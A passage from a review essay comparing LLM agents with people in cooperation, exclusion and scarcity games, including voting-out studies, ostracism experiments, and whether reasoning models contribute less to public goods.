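Rehm also took a real law from one of the games and changed when it would remove someone. One version named an agent on the ballot and would remove it immediately. It passed 8.3% of the time. The other would remove agents who couldn't meet their needs if the stock fell to 10 units or below, and it passed 54.7% of the time.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain most of this gap. When voters read the full code, they still preferred the delayed removal, by 35.4% to 4.2%. Across both forms of the ballot, most voters mentioned the removal when explaining their vote on the delayed version.

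Rehm attributes the gap to how the choice is presented to voters. However, a delayed removal is also a milder act, because the crisis may never come. In the main games, groups removed someone after 24 of the 66 exile laws that named no immediate victim, compared with 28 of the 31 that did. Voters can accept a rule for emergencies and refuse to remove someone today without contradicting themselves.

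A follow-up test separated the effect of the delay from the effect of naming the victim. When Rehm added the future victim's name to the delayed law, support fell from 54% to 15% if the victim was the voter, but only from 56% to 51% if it was a peer. Even without the name, a careful voter could have used the list of recent catches to work out who was at risk, but the models apparently didn't do this or didn't act on it.

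### When everyone has to name a target

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Exclusion, a game in which every agent must name another agent to remove each round. Agents in the fishery, by contrast, can vote against every exile bill. Each agent in Exclusion sends its vote and a short message to two others, and an agent leaves if about two-thirds of the group name it. The groups have 9, 12 or 25 agents, which run on small open models from up to five families, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS.

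The whole group wins if it shrinks to a set size in time. A group of nine, with three agents from each of three families, has to remove six members within 20 rounds. No agent gains anything by staying or loses anything by leaving. Even a group that would rather keep everyone has to remove most of its members to win, so the game measures how well agents agree on whom to remove rather than how willing they are to exclude.

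Del Giudice and colleagues tested whether agents split into camps when they can see each agent's model family. They looked for clusters of agents that wrote to one another and then voted alike, and scored how closely these clusters matched the family labels, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect match). When agents saw no labels, the scores were between 0.02 and 0.08. When they saw true labels, the scores were between 0.55 and 0.76, and with shuffled labels they were nearly as high.

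The camps also formed when the researchers replaced the family names with colours, so neither the models' reputations nor their writing styles can explain most of the effect. Del Giudice and colleagues cite Henri Tajfel's experiments, in which people also favoured their own group when the groups were arbitrary and they had nothing to gain.

The labels made it harder for groups to succeed. With true labels, groups of nine succeeded 11% less often than groups without labels, and groups of twelve succeeded 39% less often. In groups of 25, none of the labelled runs succeeded, and only 8 of the 100 unlabelled runs did.

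The voting threshold may explain why twelve agents had more trouble than nine. Removing a member takes six votes in a full group of nine, so two camps of three can do it together. In a group of twelve it takes eight votes, so three of the four camps have to agree.

The clusters show who voted alike, but not whom they voted against. A camp could agree to remove one of its own members and still get a high score. To find out whether agents exclude outsiders, a researcher would have to compare how often they vote against agents who share their label and against those who don't, adjusting for group size. Letting agents abstain would also show whether they want to remove anyone.

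### Barring a free rider for one round

Exclusion can also work as a threat that a group may rarely need to carry out. In a 2014 experiment by Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 216 people played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 10 points per round, and contributions to the group were doubled. Everyone played six rounds in each of three conditions, with new partners every round.

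In the basic condition, players learned only what the members of their current group had contributed. In the gossip condition, they could also send an anonymous note about one of those members to that person's next partners. In the ostracism condition, players read these notes and could then vote anonymously to bar someone from the coming round. A player who received at least two votes was barred and earned nothing that round, while the other three played with a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 2.

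With the lower multiplier, contributors lose nothing by barring a complete free rider. Suppose three players contribute 10 points each and the fourth contributes nothing. Their 30 points double to 60, so the contributors end up with 15 points each and the free rider with 25. If they bar the free rider, the 30 points become only 45, but each contributor still gets 15. If they instead bar someone who would have contributed all 10 points, each of them loses 5 points, so a player who cares only about points has no reason to do it.

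*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o agents. Each agent had an invented personality, such as an altruistic charity director or a ruthless executive, and was prompted to consider what the others might do. In a second version, agents were also prompted to focus on "selfishly maximizing" their own earnings. The table gives the average contribution over six rounds, out of a possible 60 points.

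| | People | GPT-4o agents | GPT-4o agents told to maximize earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic game | 17.5 | 27.4 | 12.5 |
| Gossip | 29.8 | 35.5 | 30.4 |
| Gossip and ostracism | 42.9 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

Gossip raised contributions in all three groups. Adding ostracism raised them by another 13 points among people, about 5 points among the agents told to maximize their earnings, and about 1 point among the first set of agents, which was too little to distinguish from chance. This makes sense if ostracism works mainly as a threat, because an agent that already contributes for other reasons has less need of a threat.

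Cross and colleagues added the instruction about earnings after the first version had failed to reproduce the human pattern, so the improved match with people isn't an independent test. Even with that instruction, agents responded less than half as strongly to ostracism as people did. Their contributions also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points in the ostracism condition, compared with 14.8 among people.

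The agents matched people better in how contributions changed over time. Contributions from both people and the agents told to maximize earnings fell over time in the basic game and rose slightly when players could bar one another. With gossip alone, people's contributions fell while the agents' stayed about level. When Cross and colleagues also let these agents talk before each round, contributions in the ostracism condition rose from 35.8 to 38.2.

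These figures measure how players respond to the possibility of exclusion. To measure how willing players are to exclude others, a researcher would need to count the votes and compare them with what each target had contributed before the vote.

Players may also punish to improve their reputation. In an experiment by Jordan and colleagues (2016), people could pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share with someone else. Others later entrusted punishers with an average of 62% of their money, and non-punishers with 45%. When Cross and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4o agents, 65% punished if their next partner would find out and 49% if nobody would. Votes in the ostracism game are anonymous, so players can't gain trust through them. If a group votes openly, some agents may vote to bar a free rider mainly to look trustworthy.

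### Voting out rivals when nothing is scarce

*Elimination Game Benchmark*, by lechmazur, describes the Elimination Game, a contest for language models with no resource to protect and no free riders to punish. Eight models talk in public and in private pairs, then secretly vote out one player each round until two remain. The eliminated players then choose the winner.

A Claude 3.7 Sonnet player decided to turn on its closest ally because that ally was "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds". That is sensible play in this game, though in a fishery it would be hard to explain a vote against a loyal member who had taken no more than its share. Loyalty is as hard to interpret as betrayal, since a player who betrays others may lose their votes at the end. The published ranking covers 24 models, none newer than early 2025.

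## Comparing agents with people under shortage

Whether a person would refuse to feed a neighbour, as an agent might, depends on how shortage affects people. In *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024) reviewed recent studies and found that people who are short of something sometimes help others more and sometimes less.

According to one argument, shortage draws a person's attention to what is missing and uses up mental capacity, so the person relies more on habit, emotion and what others seem to expect. On this view, people facing shortage are more likely to help if helping can bring back what they lack. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, people who mainly missed company were more likely to cooperate in a public goods game and to give up time outside to shorten the lockdown. People who mainly missed their freedom were less likely to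 do either.

The effect of shortage also depends on who else is involved. Afghan farmers were less likely to punish unfair players in a dictator game in the lean season than after the harvest, and Thai rice farmers favoured their own group less before the harvest than after it. Civai and colleagues suggest that leniency benefits people in villages where everyone shares the same lean months. When people have less in common, shortage tends to make them favour their own group. For example, people who feel short of money give more to local charities than to international ones.

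An LLM agent usually knows little about its neighbours beyond their holdings and messages, so it is hard to say which pattern it should follow. Telling a model that food is low doesn't necessarily burden it the way worry burdens a person, so an agent that behaves just like a hungry person may do so for a different reason.

### Scarce pasture and destroyed money

*Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2013) compared livestock farmers from two areas of southern Namibia. The land in one area grows 400 to 800 kilograms of plants per hectare, while the land in the other grows less than 100, mainly because the soil is different. The 120 participants, 60 from each area, shared a language, an ethnic group and a religion, which makes it more plausible that differences in their behaviour came from the pasture.

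In the first game, two anonymous players each received 10 Namibian dollars. Each could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 dollars of the other's money, which never made the player who paid richer. A survival game needs a similar option to distinguish attacks driven by hostility from those driven by hunger. In the area with scarce pasture, 40% of players destroyed their partner's money, compared with 23.3% in the area with more pasture.

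That gap is less certain than it looks. Prediger and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. However, the gap remained significant in regressions that controlled for herd size, beliefs and other differences between participants.

They also asked players whether they expected their partner to destroy their money. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

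| | Scarce pasture | Richer pasture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected destruction | 14 of 15 destroyed (93%) | 11 of 16 destroyed (69%) |
| Didn't expect it | 10 of 45 destroyed (22%) | 3 of 44 destroyed (7%) |

About the same number of people in each area expected to be victims, and those in the scarce area were more likely to destroy money whatever they expected. Greater fear therefore doesn't explain the gap between the areas. However, players stated their expectations after deciding, and some may have claimed to expect an attack to justify their own attack.

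The same people also played a public goods game in groups of three. They contributed 47% of their money in the scarce area and 45% in the richer one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Scarcity was linked to more destruction but not to less cooperation. A study of agents that recorded only contributions could miss a similar increase in destruction.

These farmers had lived with scarce pasture for years, but they weren't short of anything in the game itself. Prediger and colleagues also limit their conclusion about cooperation to shortages that don't threaten survival. Experiments that create a shortage inside the game have had conflicting results. Among those that Prediger and colleagues cite, university students took less from a shared pool when it was scarce, while Colombian watershed users became less cooperative after severe shortages.

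Edward Miguel's research in rural Tanzania found that murders of elderly women from poor households rose after floods and droughts ruined crops. The killers were typically relatives, who accused the women of witchcraft. These killings are far more extreme than anything in a laboratory game, but they show that people sometimes remove members of their own household when food runs short.

### Promising gifts to the unlucky

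The solidarity game more closely resembles giving to a player who has run out. In *An Experimental Solidarity Game*, Selten and Ockenfels (1995) put 120 people in Bonn into groups of three. Each player had a two-thirds chance of winning 10 German marks (DM) and otherwise got nothing. Before the draw, players stated how much they would give to the loser if they won and one other player lost, and how much to each loser if both others lost.

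Ockenfels and Weimann (1999), in *Types and patterns*, later compared the Bonn results with those of 60 people who played the same game in Magdeburg, in the former East Germany:

| | Bonn | Magdeburg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gift to a single loser | DM 2.46 | DM 1.62 |
| Average gift to each of two losers | DM 1.56 | DM 1.01 |
| Players who promised nothing | 21% | About 48% |

All three players would end up with the same amount if each winner gave DM 3.33 to each loser, whether there was one loser or two. Most people in Bonn gave something, but the average gift was smaller than that.

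The number of losers had little effect on the total that winners gave. In Bonn, a winner gave an average of DM 2.46 when there was one loser and DM 3.12 in total when there were two. The most common type of player, 36% of the sample, set aside the same total in both cases. *Self-centered and other-regarding behavior in the solidarity game*, a replication, only partly confirmed this pattern. It found that most people gave a fixed proportion when the group's total money, rather than each winner's money, was held constant.

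In a survival game, a fall in the survival rate as more players run short doesn't by itself show that the others have become less generous, because the same amount of giving may save fewer players. Suppose a player is willing to give away 2 units. If one neighbour is 2 units short, the gift saves that neighbour. If two neighbours are each 2 units short and the player splits the gift equally, both drop out.

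The comparison between the cities also shows that there is no single human baseline. Gifts to a single loser were about 50% larger in Bonn than in Magdeburg, although the experimenter, language and procedure were the same. The Magdeburg group had twice the proportion of economics students, who tend to give less, but the gap in gifts remained among students of other subjects. An agent that gave DM 2 would seem less generous than the Bonn students but more generous than those in Magdeburg.

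People in both cities predicted their neighbours' behaviour well. On average, they expected gifts to a single loser of DM 2.47 in Bonn and DM 1.60 in Magdeburg, which almost exactly matched the real averages. Ockenfels and Weimann conclude that each group was following its own norm. A researcher who compares agents with people should therefore ask both groups what they expect others to give, because an agent may share the human norm without following it, or may follow a different norm.

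### Making the comparison fair

A comparison should give people and agents the same rules, starting amounts, number of rounds and information about one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) copied a public goods experiment that 96 people had played in St. Gallen, Switzerland. Groups of four played the public goods game described earlier for ten rounds, with 20 tokens each. Teo ran 24 groups of agents to match the number of people, and showed each agent its own history and the others' anonymous contributions.

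The agents also need to be told whom they are playing with. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), the prompt follows the instructions from a human experiment and tells the model that its neighbours are human. This matters because some models treat people and other AIs differently, as Gemma 3 27B did in the ultimatum game. But copying instructions too closely can leave in sentences that make little sense to a model, such as this prompt's mention of clicking a button.

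Stakes are harder to match, because the Namibian farmers earned about three-quarters of a day's wage, while an agent's points are only numbers in a prompt. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, point out that language models have no natural equivalent of a reward, and suggest motivating them with a role or social identity instead. That adds another difference unless people get the same role. It would be simpler to add a second group of people who play only for points. Comparing them with the paid group would show how much of the gap between people and agents could come from money.

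Sampling one model 96 times also shows only how much that model's answers vary, whereas 96 people differ in character, upbringing and experience. Teo found that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, spread the answers around one typical choice without producing distinct types of player. Pooling different model sizes and settings raised one measure of spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

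Which agents to sample depends on the research question. Simulating a village requires a varied set of agents, but a researcher who wants to know how a particular model treats a starving neighbour can sample that model and compare its behaviour with the range seen in people.

As in the dictator game, averages can match while behaviour differs, so a fair comparison covers the whole distribution. Teo measures the difference with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance:

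*D* = max over *x* of |*F*(*x*) for agents − *F*(*x*) for people|

Here *F*(*x*) is the proportion of players who give *x* or less. Suppose half the people give nothing and half give 4 units, while every agent gives 2. The averages are equal, but *D* is 0.5 because half the people give nothing and no agent does. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when every player in one group gives more than every player in the other. The average distance between Teo's agents and the people in St. Gallen was 0.40 to 0.52, depending on model size, so even the best match was poor.

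The agents also differed from people in how their contributions changed over time. People reduced theirs by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, while the agents' rose slightly at every model size. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found a similar problem in a test of 12 models. In the first round of a public goods game, eight of the 11 models with usable data made contributions close enough to published human results to count as a match, but none matched people by the end.

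Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests, in which the researcher decides in advance how small a difference must be to count as a match. An ordinary test can miss a difference between people and agents because there are too few players, so finding no difference doesn't show that they behave alike.

Most survival games last many turns, so similar behavior by agents and people on the first turn is weak evidence of who will still be sharing on the tenth. However, both studies used fairly small open models, and the largest models of 2026 may behave differently over time. Teo's models were all from the Qwen 2.5 family of 2024, and Bin Tareaf's all ran on a single consumer graphics card.

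### Right direction, wrong size

*Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents respond to changes in a public goods game as people do. GPT-4o-mini agents played single-round games in which the researchers varied the game's name, whether players could see one another's contributions, and how much money each player had. The table shows what percentage of their money players contributed.

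| Change | People | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name changes from "Taxation Game" to "Teamwork Game" | 40% to 60% | Below 40% to above 60% |
| Hidden contributions become visible | Rises by about 6 points | 35% to 60% |
| Player with $80 joins poorer players instead of equals | Falls | 63% to 44% |

All three changes moved agents in the same direction as people, but the first two had a larger effect on agents. In a separate five-round version, agents contributed 30% in the first round of the "Taxation Game" and 75% in the "Teamwork Game". This 45-point gap is more than twice the 20-point gap among people.

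Making contributions visible had about four times as large an effect on agents as on people, but the agent and human experiments weren't well matched. The agents contributed one after another in the same room, so later players heard what earlier ones gave before choosing. In at least some of the human experiments, players revealed their contributions only after everyone had decided. The agents' extra information may explain part of the larger effect. There were also only five games per condition.

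The third change is the most relevant to shortage because it concerns how rich players act when others have less. Both people and agents with $80 contributed a smaller share when they played with poorer partners. Sreedhar and colleagues also report that agents with $20 or $50 matched people, because their contributions didn't change significantly. This is weak evidence of a match, since a test with only five or ten mixed games (the paper gives both numbers) could easily have missed a real change.

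The five-round games fit the findings of Teo and Bin Tareaf. Contributions fell from 75% to 55% among agents who had heard the cooperative name and rose from 30% to 45% among the others. Across both groups, contributions fell only from about 53% to 50%, whereas people usually contribute less as the rounds go on.

AI models can differ from people in opposite directions. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared several models with the same human data. In the public goods game, DeepSeek contributed more than people and Qwen contributed less. A researcher who tested only one of them could have concluded that AI agents in general are more cooperative than people, or that they are less cooperative.

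### Fifteen studies of agents and people

A table in Teo (2026), *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, lists fifteen studies of strategic games from 2022 to 2026. The games cover bargaining, cooperation, coordination, markets and auctions, and the studies mostly use models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. None of the games is about surviving a shortage.

Teo describes the direction of the differences as strikingly consistent, with models "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging" than people. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a public goods game, that means everyone contributes nothing, so models count as more cooperative if they contribute more than people and as closer to Nash if they contribute less. Because the description covers both results, we can't use it to predict which will occur when food runs short.

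The table also contains exceptions. Llama 3 cooperated less than people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more. Several models did worse than people in a game that required coordination.

The sizes of the differences between agents and people are mostly missing, because Teo worked from abstracts, which rarely contain comparable figures. The clearest figures come from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Two of the fifteen studies had no human group, according to Teo's table, and several others took their human figures from earlier literature, although Teo introduces all fifteen as direct comparisons with people.

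To explain the differences, Teo proposes that models reproduce the textbook solution to a game, while people's choices also reflect their limited ability to calculate. The table doesn't fit this explanation well, because it lists GPT-3.5 as fairer than people in the dictator game, where the textbook solution is to give nothing.

### The nearest survival game with human data

Slumbers and colleagues studied Port of Mars, a game that people had played in an earlier experiment by Marco Janssen and others. Five players, as settlers on Mars, share infrastructure that wears down each round. They can spend their time maintaining it or collecting resources that earn them points. If the infrastructure falls below a minimum, the game ends for everyone. Players can also claim "dirty" cards, which give them points but damage the infrastructure.

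In the human experiment, a survey sorted players into four types according to their values. Slumbers and colleagues gave agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, short descriptions of the same types. The table shows each type's rate of dirty cards:

| Type | People | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical individualist | 14.3% | 15% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 14% | 13% |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 11.5% | 7% |
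| Egalitarian communitarian | 8% | 4% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is 11 percentage points for agents and about 6 for people. One likely reason is that a person who values community has many other traits, while a short description gives an agent little else to act on. Agents matched people less closely on points, where hierarchical communitarians tied for second among people but came last among agents.

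Port of Mars tests whether a group can keep a shared system going. No player can be eliminated alone, so the game can't show whether people or agents would rescue one player who has run out of resources.

None of the survival simulations appears to have a human group that played the same game. Mohammadi and Yavari tested only agents, as did Masumori and Ikegami, and the "human" characters in *Survival Games* weren't real people. The follow-up study of So Long Sucker included people, but each played against three models. To find out whether people refuse a player with no chips as often as models do, researchers would have to record games among four people and count refusals in the same way.

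### An experiment that would supply the human group

A suitable experiment could combine the solidarity game with a survival line. Four players each need 3 units of food. A lottery leaves one of them with nothing and gives the other three equal amounts. Before the draw, every player states how much they would give if they were lucky, so each game yields four decisions. The researcher varies only how much food the lucky players get:

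| Food per lucky player | Sufficiency ratio | Spare units each | What it takes to save the fourth player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3 | One player can do it alone |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2 | At least two must give |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | All three must give |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | Nobody can help and stay in |

In a baseline version, the unlucky player gets 3 units and the others 6, so nobody is short.

Players who finish with at least 3 units earn $6, plus 50 cents for each unit they have left over. The others earn nothing. In the first three rows, the lucky players give up a total of $1.50 to save someone else's $6, and only the number of people who have to help changes. Letting half the groups talk before they decide would show how many rescues fail because players can't coordinate. A separate decision, adapted from the Namibian experiment, would let each player pay 50 cents to destroy $2.50 of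 another player's earnings.

People would play for money in one set of groups and for points in another. In a third set, copies of a model would take the three lucky places and a real person would take the fourth. The researcher would pay that person whatever they earned from the models' gifts. The researcher could then truthfully tell the models in the prompt that a person's earnings depended on their decision, although the models would still lose nothing by giving.

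To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in Namibia (40% against 23.3%), the researcher would need about 120 people in each condition, twice as many as Prediger and colleagues had in each area.

The main result would be how much people and models each change their giving between the baseline and a shortage. Suppose people give in 70% of their decisions when nobody is short and in 50% when the ratio is 1, while a model gives in 95% and 75% of its decisions, respectively. The model is more generous than people in both conditions, but shortage reduces its giving by the same 20 percentage points.

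## Whether longer reasoning makes agents less generous

How much a model gives may also depend on how long it reasons before answering. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out many intermediate steps before it answers. The strongest version of the claim is that these models contribute less to group projects, give less to strangers and leave whole groups poorer than models that answer at once. If this holds in survival games, the agents best able to plan for a shortage would also be the least likely to help others through it.

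### The same games with and without reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first varied only how long GPT-4o reasoned. The model played a single round of a public goods game in a group of four, where it could keep 100 points or contribute all of them. Contributions were doubled and split equally among the four players, so a player who contributed lost 50 points and each of the other three gained 50.

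GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once. It contributed far less often with five or six written reasoning steps, and the rate was 33% with 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut the rate by 57.7%. GPT-4o also wrote the list of steps, and the last step in Li and Shirado's example is to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The drop with written steps may therefore partly reflect their content.

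They then compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials per game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives 200. Each cell below shows the result without reasoning, then with it.

| Pair | Average gift as dictator | Gave in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
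| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

All twelve comparisons go in the same direction, but the sizes of the differences vary widely. Only the Claude 3.7 Sonnet comparison uses the same model with reasoning off and on, and that model still cooperated almost every time with reasoning on. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. In the dictator game, the reasoning models gave about as much as the people in Engel's data (28%) or more.

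The clearest evidence of harm to groups comes from a ten-round version with GPT-4o and o1. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. These totals are consistent with measuring how much more a group earned than if every agent had kept everything, a gain that can't exceed 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from contributions it didn't match. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, so a free rider can lower a group's earnings by more than the effect of its own missing contributions.

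### Choosing a group that can punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents decide whether to join a group whose members could punish one another. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent picked one of two groups, received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to that group's public goods game, which had a multiplier of 1.6. In one group, members could then spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent gave another member 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. The reported payoffs imply that members of the other group also received the extra 20 tokens but could only keep them.

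The human figures come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. A free rider here is a player who contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | Near 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
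| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

Every model without reasoning contributed more than every reasoning model. But the two groups contain different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the gap. In the only comparison within one model, however, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort rose. This evidence is also weak, because the high-effort figure comes from a single run. The o1-preview figure also comes from a single run.

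Contributing more didn't make the high-effort group richer. Its contributions should have given each agent about 47.5 tokens a round, but agents earned only 37. Rewards only transfer tokens between agents, so punishment must have destroyed the difference. Each agent would have earned 40 tokens a round if nobody had contributed or punished.

People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, but every model rewarded more often than it punished. The comparisons of group choice and free riding slightly favor people, because their figures come from the final rounds, after many had moved to the group with sanctions, while the agents' figures average all 15 rounds.

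### What newer models do

In newer models, the gap between reasoning and answering at once mostly disappears. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always made the selfish choice in single-round games. So did two models that answered without built-in reasoning, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though about 20% of the time in the public goods game. The prompt told every agent to maximize its own points, so these results don't show what the models do without that goal.

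Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested a much larger set of games and found that reasoning had little effect on cooperation. Across ten cooperation games, most of them with ten rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 28.5% without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cooperated 36.6% of the time, compared with 31.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning did change how the models played in games that test strategic thinking, where it raised scores in all three comparisons.

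The company that made the model mattered more than reasoning. Among 25 models, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell across generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano's 1.5%, and rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Affonso lists GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini as non-thinking although both can reason before answering, so reasoning may still explain part of OpenAI's decline.

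The range also mixes results from two designs. The most expensive models, including Opus 4.6, played only against fixed programmed strategies, while the cheaper ones also played against one another. First-round choices avoid this problem because no opponent has acted yet. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 100% of first rounds and GPT-5 Nano in 2.4%, so opponents' moves don't explain the large gap between them.

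Cooperation also depends heavily on the setting. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but in only 12.8% of the first rounds of Affonso's games. The prompts and payoffs differed, and Affonso told players how many rounds they would play. The difference between the two rates is about as large as the difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1.

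Switching reasoning off doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varies how many past rounds an agent can see. In one of its games, with reasoning off, GPT-OSS 20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80. Gemma 3 12B cooperated in nearly every round, regardless of how many past rounds it saw.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that reasoning models are better at working out which move earns them the most. A model that answers immediately may contribute because it has learned to sound cooperative, or because it misunderstands the incentives. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest contributor in the game with sanctions, gave maximizing its own payoff as one reason for contributing all 20 tokens. In a group of seven, a player who contributes 20 tokens gets 4.6 back, so Llama would lose 15.4 unless the others responded with rewards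 or larger contributions.

If reasoning makes models more selfish by improving their calculations, a model without reasoning should become just as selfish when the prompt includes the results of those calculations. Reasoning should also make no difference in the dictator game, which requires no calculation, but all four reasoning models gave less there. The drop was much larger in the prisoner's dilemma for two of the model pairs, which is consistent with the calculation explanation. However, a model in that game can give only 100 points or none, so becoming slightly less generous may be enough to change its choice.

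Agents don't always need long reasoning to spot a selfish opportunity. In Affonso's games, GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, cooperated in 47% of ninth rounds but only 1.5% of tenth rounds, when nobody could retaliate any more. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% to zero, while Opus 4.6's stayed at about 57%.

A second possibility is that reasoning models pursue the goal in their prompt more effectively, whatever it is. This could explain the selfish choices in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments. It can't fully explain the other two results, because neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told agents to maximize anything. A model could still infer such a goal from playing a game with points.

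To test whether reasoning changes giving by making a model follow its stated goal more closely, a researcher could run one model with reasoning on and off under three instructions: maximize your own points, maximize the group's points, or no goal at all. If this explanation is right, reasoning should reduce giving under the first instruction, increase it under the second and change little under the third. If reasoning instead helps the model calculate how to serve a selfish preference, it should reduce giving under the third as well. The rest of the wording would have to stay the same, since instructions can affect a model's choices in other ways.

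The third explanation is that developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answer. A social dilemma resembles an exam question whose textbook answer, for a single round, is to keep the money. Li and Shirado similarly suggest that reasoning techniques come partly from work on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning, which would explain why recent models defect even when they answer immediately.

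If training is responsible, the selfishness should remain when reasoning is off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't fit this explanation well, because it had the training but cooperated with reasoning on and off. GPT-4o doesn't fit well either, since it isn't a reasoning model but became less cooperative when it had to write out steps. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, one on mathematics and the other on negotiations with many acceptable outcomes. Both would then play with reasoning off, no stated goal and the arithmetic already worked out in the prompt. If the copy trained on mathematics still gave less, better calculation or goal-following could not easily explain the difference.

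Some failures to help fit none of the three very well. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents lose nothing by sharing information, and sharing freely works better than any trading strategy, yet some models withheld information. An analysis of 8,807 private notes from 45 runs found that these models treated information as something to bargain with. The notes may be rationalizations, but models that calculated correctly would have shared.

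### When calculation favours sharing

Self-interest can also favour cooperation, and Tewolde and colleagues tested several ways to make it do so. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If both players sign a contract requiring a lone defector to give the other player 2 points, the defector ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then scores more by cooperating, whatever the other does.

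A mediator can achieve something similar without payments. If both players let it decide, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player, so nobody can lose by letting it decide. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the contracts and mediators.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the six models achieved on average across the four games. 0% is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

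| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- |
| Single round, no help | 7% |
| New partners, with a record that includes their past partners' histories | 23% |
| New partners, with a simpler record of their past play | 32% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

The models mostly justified their choices by their own gain, so they cooperated out of self-interest. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash earned about as much under a mediator as it did without reasoning, and slightly less under contracts. Records of past play scored low, which is a bad sign for survival games in which players give in the hope that others will remember. Agents even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

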